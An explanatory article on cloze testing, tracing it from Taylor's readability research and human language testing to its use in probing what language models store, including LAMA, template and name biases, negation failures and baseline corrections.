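# What Cloze Testing Research Implies for Probing a Language Model's Knowledge Apart from Its Stated Claims

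## What a cloze test is and how language models came to be given one

A cloze test gives the reader a passage with some words replaced by blanks, and the reader tries to restore the missing words. Teachers use cloze tests to check how well pupils read and how well foreign learners know a language, and psychologists use them to measure how predictable a word is in its sentence. *Seventy Years of Cloze Testing* (Špetla and Foltýnek, 2026) reviews the research and finds that researchers have asked throughout the method's history what the test measures when a reader restores a word correctly.

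Language models, the programs behind chatbots, learn to predict words from very large amounts of text. Since 2019, researchers have given them blanks of this kind to fill in, hoping to find out what information a model carries without relying on what it asserts when asked. Whether this works depends on what filling in a blank measures, a question researchers have long asked about human readers.

### Taylor's procedure

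Wilson Taylor, an American communication researcher, introduced the cloze test in 1953. He took its name from "closure", the Gestalt psychologists' word for the tendency to see a broken circle as a whole one. One of his examples was "Chickens cackle and ___ quack", where almost anyone will write "ducks".

Taylor wanted to measure readability, meaning how easy a text is to understand. Existing formulas estimated it by counting features such as long sentences and unfamiliar words, but did not account for what the reader already knew. Taylor instead removed words from the text and measured how well readers could restore them. In the standard version, as Špetla and Foltýnek describe it, the tester takes a passage of about 300 words and removes every nth word, often every fifth, regardless of what it is. This method is called fixed-ratio deletion. The blanks are all the same length so that they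 give no hint. Only the original word counts as correct, though testers usually forgive a misspelling. The tester adds up all the readers' scores for each passage, and the passage with the highest total is the most readable.

Taylor chose mechanical deletion deliberately. Some words are much easier to restore than others, but if enough are deleted this way, the blanks will include every kind of word in roughly the same proportions as the text. Gibbs (1976), in *The Cloze Procedure as a Testing and Teaching Device*, recounts Taylor's first experiments. Cloze scores ranked three passages in the same order of difficulty as the two leading formulas did, whether Taylor removed every fifth word, every tenth word or a random tenth of the words.

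Exact-word scoring has held up well for native speakers, even though a reader who writes "big" for "large" gets no credit. In 1965 the reading researcher John Bormuth sorted answers into seven classes by meaning and grammar and found that counting only exact, grammatically correct answers gave the most valid scores. With foreign learners, exact scoring can make the test too hard, and many testers accept any word that fits. Psychologists often record a word's cloze probability, the share of people who fill a given blank with it, instead of marking answers. This is the nearest human counterpart to the probabilities a language model produces.

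Taylor also distinguished his test from a sentence-completion test, in which an examiner picks each blank to check a specific piece of knowledge. His procedure deleted words without selecting them for what they would test, and it measured how closely the reader's language habits matched the writer's. Testers now use the term "rational deletion" when they choose which words to remove based on the skill or knowledge needed to restore them.

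In *Recent Developments in the Use of "Cloze Procedure"*, Taylor (1956) reported that cloze scores also tracked differences in people's comprehension, intelligence and knowledge. A year later, as Gibbs describes, he compared three versions of the test. One could remove any word, one removed only words that readers had found hard to restore (nouns, verbs and adverbs), and one removed only easy words such as articles and pronouns. The first version did as well as the others or better for every purpose except finding out what people already knew about a technical subject, for which removing the hard words worked better.

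Completion tests are older than Taylor. In 1895 the school authorities of Breslau, who were considering longer school sessions, appointed the psychologist Hermann Ebbinghaus to a commission on the matter. He devised the first well-known completion test, in which pupils restored missing words or syllables, and published it in 1897 in *Über eine neue Methode zur Prüfung geistiger Fähigkeiten* ("On a new method of testing mental abilities"). He meant it to measure mental fatigue. According to David Shakow's encyclopedia article *Ebbinghaus, Hermann*, it failed at that, but the scores correlated highly with the pupils' rank and scholarship. This is an issue of construct validity, which is how far a test measures the quality that people say it measures.

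### Where a correct answer can come from

Here is a short passage with three blanks.

> Marta had been looking forward (1) ___ the conference for months. It was in Nairobi, and she had never been there. The night before her flight to (2) ___ she hardly slept. At the airport she changed her money into the currency of (3) ___.

The first word is "to". English speakers can supply it without knowing anything about Marta or conferences, because "looking forward to" is a fixed phrase. This is surface fluency, the ability to produce a likely word from grammar, word frequency and common phrasing alone. The second word is "Nairobi". Phrasing doesn't help here, because a flight can go anywhere, but the answer is in the previous sentence. Finding it takes contextual inference, which means working out the missing word from information elsewhere in the text. The third word is "Kenya", which the passage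 never mentions, so the reader has to supply it from stored knowledge. For a language model, stored knowledge means information held in its weights, the numbers set during training.

Real blanks rarely test one piece of knowledge alone. To write "Kenya", a reader also has to infer that Marta wants the money for Nairobi. And someone who doesn't know that Nairobi is a city in Kenya might still write "Kenya" after seeing the two names together many times. Taylor's example about ducks has the same problem. A person who knows which bird quacks would give the same answer as one who has only met "ducks quack" as a phrase in children's books.

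### Putting a blank to a language model

Language models work with tokens, which are words or pieces of words. How a tester presents a blank to a model depends on how the model was trained.

A masked language model learns by doing cloze tests. During training, a program hides some of the tokens in a text, the model predicts them from the text on both sides, and each error adjusts the weights. BERT, which Google released in 2018, is the best-known example. To test such a model, one puts the mask symbol where the missing word was and reads off a probability for every token in the vocabulary:

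$$P(w \mid \text{left}, \text{right}) = \frac{e^{z_w}}{\sum_{v \in V} e^{z_v}}$$

Here $z_w$ is the model's raw score for token $w$ at the blank, "left" and "right" are the text on either side, and $V$ is the vocabulary. The division makes the probabilities add up to one. A single run of the model therefore ranks every possible answer.

An autoregressive model predicts each next token from the tokens before it. Models of the GPT family work this way. When such a model reaches a blank in mid-sentence, it has not yet seen the words that follow. The tester therefore writes out the whole sentence once for each candidate answer and asks how probable each version is. The probability of a sentence is the product of the probabilities of its tokens, each given the ones before, and the logarithm turns this product into a sum:

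$$\text{score}(a) = \sum_{t=1}^{N} \log P(w_t \mid w_1, \dots, w_{t-1})$$

where $w_1, \dots, w_N$ are the tokens of the sentence with candidate $a$ in the blank. The candidate with the highest score wins. Words after the blank count too, because a wrong candidate can make them less likely.

Wiland, Ploner and Akbik (2024), in *BEAR*, illustrate the method with the capital of Uganda. The sentence that ends in "Kampala" scores −6.2, "Bandar Seri Begawan" −7.1, "Thimphu" −8.4 and "Buenos Aires" −9.8. The scores are negative because they are logarithms of probabilities below one. If these are natural logarithms, the model gives the Kampala sentence about two and a half times the probability of the Bandar Seri Begawan sentence, which is not a very strong preference. Summing logarithms also tends to give long names lower scores, since an extra token can never raise the sum.

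Masked models can take the same kind of test, which allows comparison across the two types. The tester hides one token of the sentence at a time, reads the probability of the true token, and adds up the logarithms:

$$\text{PLL}(S) = \sum_{t=1}^{n} \log P(s_t \mid S_{\setminus t})$$

where $S_{\setminus t}$ is the sentence $S$ without its token $s_t$. This pseudo-log-likelihood has a flaw when a name consists of several tokens, because the visible pieces of the name help to give away the hidden one. Kauf and Ivanova (2023), in *A Better Way to Do Masked Language Model Scoring*, correct for this by also hiding the later tokens of the same word.

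### LAMA

Petroni, Rocktäschel and colleagues began factual cloze testing of language models in *Language Models as Knowledge Bases?* (2019). A knowledge base is a database that stores each fact as a subject, a relation and an object, such as (Dante, born in, Florence). The researchers wanted to know how much of this kind of knowledge a model had picked up just by learning to predict words. Under their test, LAMA (for "language model analysis"), a model knows a fact if it can predict the missing object in a sentence that expresses the fact.

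For most relations, they wrote one template each by hand, such as "[S] was born in [O]", then filled in the subject and left the object blank. The largest set, T-REx, had 34,039 facts across 41 relations. Smaller sets covered people's births and deaths and common sense ("Ravens can ___"), and for another they rewrote 305 quiz-like questions as statements. Every answer had to be a single token. Since a larger vocabulary makes it harder for the right token to come first, they had all the models rank the same list of about 21,000 tokens. The score is the percentage of facts for which the right token came first, averaged over relations.

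BERT-large, with 340 million parameters, did best of the six models tested. The right-hand column shows the score for always giving the most common answer for each relation.

| Set of facts | BERT-large | Most common answer |
|---|---|---|
| T-REx, one subject to one object | 74.5 | 1.8 |
| T-REx, many subjects to one object | 34.2 | 23.9 |
| T-REx, many to many | 24.3 | 22.0 |
| T-REx, all | 32.3 | 22.0 |
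| Births and deaths | 10.5 | 4.4 |
| Common sense | 19.2 | 4.8 |

The score of 74.5 was the main evidence for stored knowledge, and guessing cannot explain it, though it comes from only two relations and 937 facts. The overall score of 32.3 is weaker evidence, because a program that always gave the most common answer for each relation would have scored 22. Petroni and colleagues noted that BERT might have learned which names occur together without "understanding" the sentences. They also regarded their scores as a lower bound on what the models knew, but later work disputes this.

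LAMA's single-token rule would exclude most country names from a test of RoBERTa, a successor of BERT. Wiland and colleagues checked the names of 194 countries and found that RoBERTa splits 88% of them into several tokens. LAMA also accepts only one answer where several are true. For "Germany shares a border with ___", it counts "Poland" as correct and "Denmark" as wrong.

Later reviews, including *Relational World Knowledge Representation in Contextual Language Models* (Safavi and Koutra, 2021), cite Taylor's 1953 paper as the origin of this kind of test. The name comes from that paper, but the design is closer to the kind of test Taylor contrasted with his own, in which someone chooses each blank in advance to check one independent fact. LAMA is an extreme form of rational deletion, and using it requires a reason to believe that a model that gives the correct word knows the fact. Taylor's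 readability scores required no such justification.

### How researchers test current models

LAMA is now mainly of historical interest. *Give Me the Facts!* (Youssef, Koraş and colleagues, 2023) counted 44 datasets for the same purpose, and the usual test today is a plain question that the model must answer without a search tool. *SimpleQA Verified* (Haas, Yona and colleagues, 2025) has 1,000 such questions. The factual-recall part of *The FACTS Leaderboard* (Cheng, Jacovi and colleagues, 2025) has 2,104, all with answers that appear in Wikipedia. Gemini 3 Pro answered 76.4% of these correctly and GPT-5 answered 55.8%, and newer models have since replaced both. The percentages do not estimate how much of Wikipedia a model has learned, because the makers deliberately kept questions that were hard for a group of other models.

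A wrong answer can mean that a fact is missing from a model's weights, or that it is encoded there but the model failed to recall it. To separate these cases, Calderon, Ben-David and colleagues (2026) returned to text completion in *Empty Shelves or Lost Keys?*. They took 2,150 facts from Wikipedia pages, cut each text off just before the answer, and had the model continue. In a second version, they ended the same text with a direct question. They counted a fact as encoded if the model got more than half of its gradable attempts right in either version. They counted it as known only if the model also passed four questions without the surrounding text, two of which gave the object and asked for the subject.

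GPT-5 and Gemini 3 Pro had encoded 95–98% of the facts but could not recall 25–33% when they had to answer without first working through intermediate steps. The cut-off text was typically about a hundred words long, so the models may have inferred some of the "encoded" facts from context. Such inference seems unlikely to explain most of the gap, because the gap is large and the researchers had tried to exclude answers that a reader could guess. *Retrieval-Constrained Decoding Reveals Underestimated Parametric Knowledge in Language Models* (2025) reports a similar result for open models, which show more factual knowledge when they must choose from a list of possible names than when they answer freely.

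### Stated claim, stored knowledge and belief

Suppose an assistant tells a user that the capital of Australia is Sydney, when it is actually Canberra. "Sydney" is the assistant's stated claim, meaning what a model asserts when it answers a user. Given the results of Calderon and colleagues, this error isn't enough to conclude that the correct answer is missing from the model's weights.

Belief requires more than stored information. A person who believes that Canberra is the capital of Australia will say so however the question is worded, and will rely on it when working out, say, which city to visit to see the parliament. A model's weights can contain information that the model doesn't use in this way. Text from the web contains the right answer many times over, along with the common mistake, corrections of it and jokes about it, and a model may well have stored all of these. Showing that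 the word "Canberra" is stored somewhere isn't enough to show which answer the model treats as true. Safavi and Koutra found broad disagreement about what counts as a language model's "knowledge", partly because each study sets its own standard for what a model should know.

The user in this example wants to know what the assistant holds true, whatever it has said. An obvious test is a cloze item, such as "The capital of Australia is ___." If the model fills the blank with "Canberra", its earlier wrong claim was not the only answer it could give. If it writes "Sydney", the weights may hold Sydney as the capital. But Sydney is also the bigger and more famous city, and a likely word after almost any mention of Australia. And if the conversation is still in the prompt, the model may have copied the word from its earlier answer.

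## What the wording of the prompt contributes to the answer

Fluency is enough to fill some blanks, such as the one in "She put the book ___ the table", where "on" is the most common preposition, or the one in the stock phrase "brothers and ___". Correct answers to these are evidence of little more than a command of English.

### Function words

Fixed-ratio deletion, such as removing every fifth word, removes many function words because they are the most frequent words in English. Function words, such as "the", "of" and "she", hold a sentence together and carry little meaning of their own. The language testers Charles Alderson and Lyle Bachman argued that readers can normally restore them from the syntax of the sentence, without using the wider text. A fixed-ratio test would then mainly test grammar, even if the tester wanted to measure something else. As McKamey (2006) recounts in *Getting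 Closure on Cloze*, both recommended rational deletion instead, in which the tester deliberately deletes words that depend on other sentences.

In two later studies, learners of English thought aloud as they took cloze tests. On a test with every sixth word removed, eight students needed only information from the same clause for most blanks. On a rational-deletion test, twelve students most often used information from elsewhere in the text. The groups were very small, but the difference is what Alderson's argument predicts.

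Other researchers argued that ordinary cloze items do draw on the wider text, and experiments with scrambled sentences gave conflicting results. Brown (2002), in *Do Cloze Tests Work?*, considers both camps partly right, since a passage contains some words that depend on the wider text and some that don't, and mechanical deletion will remove some of each. The mix can vary greatly with which words are deleted. Brown used five versions of one passage, made by shifting every deletion one or two words left or right. Among 193 Japanese students with weak English, the average exact-word score ranged from 0.72 to 3.50 out of 30 across the versions.

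McKamey tried to measure how much each skill contributes to cloze scores. Forty-eight students at the University of Hawai'i took a 50-item rational-deletion cloze test, along with tests of grammar, reading, vocabulary, nonverbal reasoning and visual closure. Visual closure is the ability to recognise a picture with parts missing, and it was included because Taylor had named the cloze procedure after it. Grammar scores accounted for 34% of the variation in cloze scores, and reading scores for another 12%. Vocabulary added nothing because it overlapped with the other two. The nonverbal tests, including visual closure, accounted for about 2%, which is no better than chance.

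Counting only what each skill contributes alone, grammar explains about 14% of the variation in scores and reading about 12%, and they share another 20%. The figures above make grammar look almost three times as important as reading because the method credits the first skill entered, here grammar, with everything the two share. More than half the variation is unexplained, and 48 people is a small sample for this kind of analysis. Still, grammar predicted the scores at least as well as reading did, even though the test was designed to focus on content words and on words that link sentences.

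### What cloze probability measures

Cloze probability, the share of people who fill a blank with a given word, is meant to estimate how strongly readers expect that word. People learn what to expect from the language around them, so their answers might match the frequencies in real text. To check this, Smith and Levy (2011), in *Cloze but no cigar*, asked 134 students to continue 300 four-word sentence openings and compared their answers with how the same openings continue in a trillion words of web text.

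| Opening | Next word | Share in web text | Share of students |
|---|---|---|---|
| He played a key… | role | 94% | 42% |
| In the winter and… | spring | 66% | 40% |
| | summer | 4.2% | 32% |
| | fall | 2.3% | 19% |
| The time needed to… | complete | 41% | 6.7% |
| | finish | 0.3% | 10% |

The correlation between the two shares, on a logarithmic scale, was only 0.52. Against a collection of printed books it was 0.59. To find out what else influenced the students, Smith and Levy fitted a model of this form:

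$$P(\text{word}) \propto p^{\alpha} \times e^{\beta x}$$

Here $p$ is the word's share in real text, and the $x$ terms are properties of the word, such as its familiarity, each with its own weight $\beta$. If $\alpha$ were 1 and the weights were zero, people's answers would match the text exactly. The estimate for $\alpha$ was 0.79, so people spread their answers more evenly than writers do. Other things being equal, a word that is 100 times as common as its rival in text would be only about 38 times as common among the answers.

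The students also favoured familiar words, concrete words and words that the opening brings to mind, such as "fall" after "winter and". That order is rare in text because Americans usually say "fall and winter", but the thought of winter still suggests "fall".

Some of these departures reflect real expectations, not just the task. In a second experiment, 38 students read sentences at their own pace. They read words with a high cloze probability faster, even after Smith and Levy controlled for how frequent the words were in text. Frequency in text explained nothing more once cloze probability was controlled for. The result was weaker with the book collection, which covered fewer of the sentences.

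Training pushes a language model's probabilities towards the frequencies in text, so they will differ from cloze probabilities even when the model is working perfectly. Model probabilities are also much finer, because each person in a cloze test gives only one answer. With 134 people, no word can have a share between zero and about 0.7%. *Clozing the Gap* (2026) considers this finer resolution as one possible reason why model probabilities now predict reading effort better than cloze probabilities do. Both kinds of probability measure how expected a word is, regardless of whether the completed sentence is true.

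### Answers that come from the template

In a factual test like LAMA, a template such as "[S] was born in ___" can favour certain answers even without a subject. Cao, Lin and colleagues (2021), in *Knowledgeable or Educated Guess?*, measured this in BERT-large by hiding the subject as well as the answer, leaving only "___ was born in ___". In more than half of LAMA's 41 relations, the model's answer probabilities without the subject correlated above 0.6 with its predictions with the subject included.

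A second test, WIKI-UNI, uses the same relations as LAMA, but every possible answer is correct equally often. The distribution of BERT's predictions hardly changed. For each relation, its five most frequent answers made up 58% of its predictions on LAMA and 52% on WIKI-UNI, although the five most common correct answers covered 48% of the facts in LAMA and only 8% in WIKI-UNI. BERT's accuracy fell from 30.4% on LAMA to 16.5% on WIKI-UNI.

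Cao and colleagues concluded that the earlier scores had mainly measured how well the templates fit the answers. For example, when BERT had to name the place where a person worked, it was right 11% of the time with the prompt "[S] used to work in ___" and 40% of the time with "[S] was born in ___", even though the second prompt is about birthplace. Scores from prompts that researchers optimise by training may also mainly measure this fit.

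But the subject also matters. On WIKI-UNI, always giving the most common answer for each relation would be right less than 2% of the time, so the template alone cannot account for the 16.5% accuracy.

A badly worded template can also hide what a model has stored. In *How to Query Language Models?*, Adolphs, Dhuliawala and Hofmann (2021) give the example of LAMA's template "[S] is affiliated with the ___ religion". Adjectives such as "Islamic" fit the blank, but only nouns such as "Islam" count as correct. They raised BERT-large's score on the T-REx facts from 32.5% to 44.8% by putting ten completed examples before each blank.

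One of their examples shows how hard such gains are to interpret. BERT's first choice to complete "Rodmarton is a ___" was "farmer". Rodmarton is an English village, and when the prompt began with "Nantmor is a village", BERT gave "village" a probability of 75.5%. But it could have copied that answer from the prompt. A fairer test began with an example about an airport, and BERT's top choices were then "town" (16.9%) and "village" (14.7%). That example still showed that the blank called for a kind of place, and BERT may have inferred the rest from how the name looks.

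### Answers that come from a name

*E-BERT* (Poerner, Waltinger and Schütze, 2019) describes a quiz contestant who correctly says that the actor Jean Marais spoke French, then says that Daniel Ceccaldi, a French actor with an Italian-sounding name, spoke Italian. The second answer makes the first seem less impressive. BERT gave both answers. It also gave Albanian for Orane Demazis and English for Annick Alane, who both spoke French.

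Poerner and colleagues removed the easy questions from LAMA in two steps to find out how much such guessing had raised BERT's scores. They first deleted facts whose answer is part of the subject's name, such as the fact that Apple makes the Apple Watch. Then, for questions about people, they asked BERT which language, city or country each part of the person's name was common in. They deleted the question if the correct answer was among BERT's top three guesses.

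| Questions | BERT-base | BERT-large |
|---|---|---|
| All | 29.2 | 30.6 |
| Without answers contained in the name | 22.3 | 24.6 |
| Also without revealing personal names | 20.2 | 23.0 |

Most of the drop came from the first step, which addressed the cruder form of the problem. The filtering might also have left questions that were harder for other reasons. To check this, Poerner and colleagues tested a version of BERT that represented each name with a vector learned from Wikipedia instead of its spelling. Its score fell only from 29.1 to 28.2, so the names themselves had probably helped the original BERT.

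Guesses of this kind can be very consistent. Saynova, Hagström and colleagues (2024), in *Fact Recall, Heuristics or Pure Guesswork?*, gave GPT-2 XL and two Llama 2 models templates filled with invented people, about whom no model can have stored a fact. The researchers counted an answer as confident if it was among a model's top three for at least five rewordings of the sentence, and they still collected thousands of confident answers that rested on a cue in the name or the template. The same answer to several paraphrases is therefore not enough to show that a model has recalled a fact.

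They also examined 1,209 facts that GPT-2 XL completes correctly and that other researchers had used to study where models store facts. They judged that 510 of these answers probably relied on such cues.

### Negation and misleading words

If a model completes a sentence by recalling a fact, adding "not" should change the answer. *Negated and Misprimed Probes for Pretrained Language Models* (Kassner and Schütze, 2019) tested this with negated versions of LAMA's sentences. BERT-large completed both "Birds can ___" and "Birds cannot ___" with "fly". In the largest group of facts, its first answer stayed the same after negation in 45% of cases. For ELMo, another model of the period, the figure was as high as 89%.

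A second test put a misleading word in front of sentences that BERT-large had completed correctly. Given "Talk? Birds can ___", BERT now answered "talk". People show a milder form of this effect, as with "winter" and "fall". In the largest group of facts, BERT got 22% of the answers wrong after a random word, and 60% wrong after an incorrect answer it had already ranked highly, such as "Prussia" before "Munich is located in ___". It still got 41% wrong when twenty neutral sentences came between the word and the sentence to be completed.

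Kassner and Schütze took this as evidence that BERT mostly matched patterns rather than recalling facts. They suspected that negated sentences were too rare in its training text, but a further experiment suggests that adding more would not have been enough. They trained a new BERT on artificial sentences, half of them with "not". It memorised these sentences but got only 20% right on new ones. After further training to label sentences as true or false, it got all of them right. So the model could learn negation, but did not learn it from filling in blanks.

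These results are now mainly historical, but the faults persist. According to a summary in *Benchmarking LLM Competence on Logical Inference over Probability Operators* (2026), in tests published in 2023, larger models handled negation no better than smaller ones, or even worse. Only instruction tuning, which further trains a model to follow requests, improved their handling of it.

In *How Do LLMs Change Predictions Under Negation?*, Yoon, Lim and colleagues (2026) gave eight recent models pairs of prompts such as "What is the capital of Spain?" and "What is not the capital of Spain?" They asked the two questions separately and counted only cases where the model answered the first correctly. Their full set of 105,048 pairs covers factual questions, sentence completions, logic puzzles and questions about images. The table shows how often four of the models gave the same answer to the negated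 prompt.

| Model | All types | Factual questions | Sentence completions |
|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-5.6 Luna | 52.0% | 44.7% | 56.4% |
| Claude Sonnet 5 | 39.7% | 33.7% | 49.0% |
| Gemma 3 27B | 37.4% | 31.8% | 55.2% |
| Llama 3.1 8B | 71.1% | 56.7% | 86.5% |

Some repetition may be a sensible response to a strange question. A person asked what is not the capital of Spain might also assume the question contained a typing error. This explanation is weaker for a completion such as "The occupation of Enrico Chiesa is not ___", and all eight models did worse on completions than on the factual questions.

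Yoon and colleagues also found that models repeated an answer more often when they had been more confident of it. They examined the internals of four of the open models and found that "not" weakens the retrieval of the original answer and strengthens some alternative of the same kind, such as another city. When the original answer has strong support, the weakening may not be enough to change the answer. This counts against Kassner and Schütze's interpretation, at least for newer models. A model that completes "Birds cannot" with "fly" may well have stored that birds can fly. The error does show that the completion does not reliably express what the whole sentence means.

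Misleading words in the prompt can still change a model's answer. *Llama See, Llama Do* (2025) reports that Llama models give a higher probability to any token that has already appeared in the prompt, even one chosen at random, and calls this "contextual entrainment". A true statement can have the same effect. In an example from *From Relation-Specific Heads to Shared Interventions* (2026), an irrelevant fact about another country makes "Tokyo" more likely where the correct answer is "Beijing".

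Liu and Chu (2026), in *Sentence-Level Contextual Entrainment in Large Language Models*, measured what this does to accuracy. They asked questions such as "Which country is Tokyo in?" either alone, after a true but irrelevant sentence ("Paris is part of France") or after a false one ("Tokyo is part of France"). They used three open models, each in a base version, trained only to predict text, and an instruction-tuned version. These are the averages:

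| Sentence before the question | Base models | Instruction-tuned models |
|---|---|---|
| None | 67.9% | 80.3% |
| True but irrelevant | 35.6% | 76.2% |
| False | 29.9% | 63.0% |

The irrelevant sentence is the cleaner test, because a model that answers "France" after the false sentence may be taking that sentence as true. On that test, instruction tuning removes most of the problem. The base models' losses are also hard to interpret. One fell to 7.6% after a true sentence but only to 29.3% after a false one, so distraction by a wrong answer can't be the only cause. All three models are small by current standards, and in a wider comparison Liu and Chu found that the pull towards repeating a sentence generally weakens somewhat as models grow.

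### Subtracting what the template contributes

Since a template favours some answers whatever the subject, one remedy is to measure that preference and subtract it. This is the subject-removed baseline:

$$\text{gain}(o) = \log P(o \mid s, r) - \log P(o \mid r)$$

Here $s$ is the subject, $r$ is the relation as worded in the template, and $o$ is a possible object. The first term is the usual score for the object, and the second is its score with the subject left out. A positive result means the subject made the object more likely.

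Suppose a model has to complete "Astrid Lindgren was born in ___". The numbers here are invented.

| Answer | Without the subject | With the subject | Gain |
|---|---|---|---|
| London | 0.08 | 0.06 | −0.29 |
| Sweden | 0.005 | 0.05 | 2.30 |

London is more probable than Sweden because so many sentences about births mention it. But the author's name makes London slightly less likely and Sweden ten times as likely, so Sweden has the higher gain.

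With a masked language model, the tester can hide the subject, as Cao and colleagues did. With an autoregressive model, the tester has to put other text in its place, as in "This person was born in ___", or average the model's predictions over many subjects. These choices can give different baselines, so the tester has to report which one they used.

The method is closely related to one that Holtzman, West and colleagues (2021) proposed in *Surface Form Competition* for a different problem. A model's probabilities for all possible continuations add up to one, so different names for the same thing split the probability between them. If a model gives "computer" a probability of 0.30, "PC" 0.25 and "typewriter" 0.35, "typewriter" comes first, although answers that mean a computer total 0.55. Holtzman and colleagues correct for this by comparing each answer's probability with how likely that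 answer already was in that kind of task, without the specific question.

To see why this helps, suppose that "PC" always gets a fixed share $c$ of the probability $P(C)$ that goes to the concept of a computer. The share then cancels out:

$$\log\big(c\,P(C \mid s,r)\big) - \log\big(c\,P(C \mid r)\big) = \log P(C \mid s,r) - \log P(C \mid r)$$

Some distortion remains if the subject itself changes the share, for instance because people writing about it prefer "PC". If the tester can list all the acceptable names, adding up their probabilities before taking the logarithm is simpler.

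The gain has its own weakness with very rare words. A word whose probability rises from one in a billion to one in ten million gains 4.6, twice as much as Sweden in the table, but is still a very unlikely answer. Researchers therefore need to consider the original probabilities too.

A larger limitation is that the gain includes everything the subject contributes, even mere association. "Astrid Lindgren" looks like a Swedish name, so a model trained on no text about her might show the same rise for "Sweden". In "The capital of Australia is ___", the word "Australia" makes "Sydney" far more likely than it would be if no country were named, because the two names often occur together. The subtraction removes the effect of Sydney's general popularity but not this association.

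Separating stored facts from associations between names requires changing the relation while keeping the subject. Youssef and colleagues describe a method that compares an object's probability in a sentence with the right relation to its probability in one with a wrong relation. For Australia, a tester could compare "The capital of Australia is ___" with "The largest city in Australia is ___". An association between the names alone should raise the probability of "Sydney" about equally in both sentences, but a model that has stored the right facts should give "Canberra" the higher probability in the first and "Sydney" the higher probability in the second.

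## What the surrounding text contributes to the answer

Readers can restore "Nairobi" in the passage about Marta only by using the sentence before the one with the blank. Researchers have long disagreed about how many blanks in an ordinary cloze test require text from outside their own sentence. If readers can fill most blanks from the sentence around them, a high score is weak evidence that they followed the passage. The same problem arises when a model completes a sentence at the end of a longer prompt, because the word it supplies may come from the prompt, the weights or both.

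### The scrambling experiments

To find out whether readers use other sentences to fill in a blank, experimenters shuffled the sentences. One group of readers takes an ordinary cloze test, and a similar group takes the same test with its sentences in random order. Shuffling preserves the clues within each sentence, so if the second group scores lower, it is probably because they lost the connections between sentences.

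McKamey recounts conflicting results. In 1977 Chihara, Oller, Weaver and Chávez-Oller tested native and non-native speakers on two passages, one with every sixth word removed and one with every seventh. Both groups did worse when the sentences were out of order, and the researchers concluded that links between sentences affect cloze scores.

Neither Kibby (1980) nor Shanahan, Kamil and Tobin (1982) found a significant effect of order among native speakers. Henk and Cziko each published replies, and Shanahan answered them in 1983.

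*The Cloze Procedure and Intersentential Comprehension in College-Level German* (Markham, 1988) explains problems with how both sides shuffled their texts. Shuffling sentences of different lengths upsets the regular spacing of the blanks. Shanahan's group avoided this by lengthening or shortening sentences until each had a multiple of five words. Henk objected that this editing had probably disturbed the links between sentences. If so, even the ordered version read unnaturally, which might be why order made no difference. Chihara's group left the sentences alone but printed the shuffled ones as a numbered list and the ordered ones as a continuous passage, so the layout could account for some of the lower scores. Cziko's 1978 study, which McKamey counts in support of Chihara, cut the text into segments without regard to where sentences ended. This also destroys clues within sentences, so a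 lower score there could come from losing those clues or from losing the links between sentences.

Markham tried to avoid these faults in a test of 124 university students of German. The ordered passages had every eighth word removed, and the shuffled ones kept the same blanks, with slightly varied spacing. Markham gave students only thirty minutes so that they would have little time to work out the original order. They restored 34.0% of the exact words in the ordered passages and 31.0% in the shuffled ones, or 62.5% and 59.7% with synonyms accepted. Neither difference was statistically significant, and Markham concluded that the cloze test is mainly a sentence-level task. But the two groups had only 41 and 43 students, too few to rule out a real difference of several points.

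In a more convincing part of the study, Markham moved five sentences from each passage into the other, where the surrounding story was no help. With synonyms accepted, students correctly filled 46.1% of the blanks in these sentences, compared with 46.9% when the sentences were in their own passage.

Mayer, in *The Effect of Intersentential Constraints on Cloze Test Performance*, tested whether sentence order and readers' prior knowledge affect cloze scores. Fourth graders, seventh graders and adults at university took cloze tests with every fifth word removed, along with a multiple-choice test on the passage's general topic. Sentence order made a significant difference in two of the twelve versions of the cloze test, and prior knowledge did in five. If Mayer used the usual 5% threshold, two or more significant results out of twelve would occur by chance about one time in eight, but five would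 almost never occur by chance. The evidence for prior knowledge is therefore much stronger than the evidence for order, although people who know more about a topic may also be better readers in general. Mayer suggested that skill with language may matter more in such tests than understanding the gist of the passage.

Even if a flawless experiment found that sentence order had no effect, it would not show that readers ignore other sentences. Shuffling leaves every sentence on the page, so a reader can still find "Nairobi" wherever its sentence has moved. Moving a sentence into an unrelated passage, as Markham did, is a stricter test. An average over all the blanks can also hide a large effect on a few of them. Suppose 20 blanks in 100 depend on other sentences, and readers restore 60% of these with the full passage but only 10% without it. The total score then falls by only ten percentage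 points, although readers now miss 18 of those 20 blanks.

### From whole tests to single blanks

Researchers therefore began to ask which blanks require the wider text, rather than whether the whole test does. *What Makes a Cloze Item Difficult?* called it unlikely that cloze items test only skills within the clause, and "equally absurd" that they test only links between sentences.

Bachman sorted blanks by where a reader would presumably find the information needed to fill them: in the same clause, the same sentence, another sentence or the text as a whole, or outside the text. He compared how hard the classes were and concluded that a tester can make a test depend more on the sentence or more on the passage by choosing the blanks. The weakness, as McKamey points out, is that Bachman alone classified the blanks. According to Kleijn (2018), the results were significantly different when Jonz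 later classified the same blanks.

Estimates of how many blanks in ordinary cloze tests depend on the wider text also vary with the definition used. Kleijn reports that Jonz found that 32% of blanks needed information from beyond the sentence, while Brown classed 56 to 70% as "cohesive" items, words that help tie a text together. But a cohesive word can still be easy to guess from its own sentence.

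The think-aloud studies described earlier relied on test takers' reports instead of one expert's judgement. Trace (2016), in *A Validation Argument for Cloze Test Item Function in Second Language Assessment*, ran an experiment in which native English speakers, recruited online, filled in blanks with different amounts of the surrounding text visible. Trace then classified each blank by the smallest amount of text people needed to produce the correct word consistently. This minimum-context method requires no theory about what kind of information a blank ought to need.

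*The Influence of Passage Cohesion on Cloze Test Item Difficulty* (Trace, 2023) applied it to 449 blanks from 15 passages in which every twelfth word was missing. The paper also reports the counts below and how difficult the blanks were for 2,246 Russian and Japanese learners.

| What people needed to restore the word | Blanks | Average difficulty |
|---|---|---|
| The sentence | 100 | 0.11 |
| The wider text | 72 | 0.54 |
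| Text was not enough, or several answers were possible | 277 | 2.19 |

The difficulties are measured in logits, a scale based on the odds of a correct answer, and exclude 72 blanks that did not suit the analysis. A learner with a 50% chance of correctly filling an average sentence-level blank would have about a 39% chance on one that needs the wider text, and about an 11% chance on one in the last group. The difference between sentence-level blanks and those that need the wider text was not statistically significant, so blanks that need more text are not necessarily much harder.

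The last group contains 62% of the blanks, which Trace attributes mainly to exact-word scoring. If the original word was "large" and most people write "big", more text won't help, because both words fit. Exact-word scoring puts that blank in the same group as one that requires outside knowledge, and the results don't show how many blanks are of each kind. Blanks that need the wider text make up 16% of the total, but 42% of those that Trace could assign to either the sentence or the wider text. Jonz's figure of 32% is between the two.

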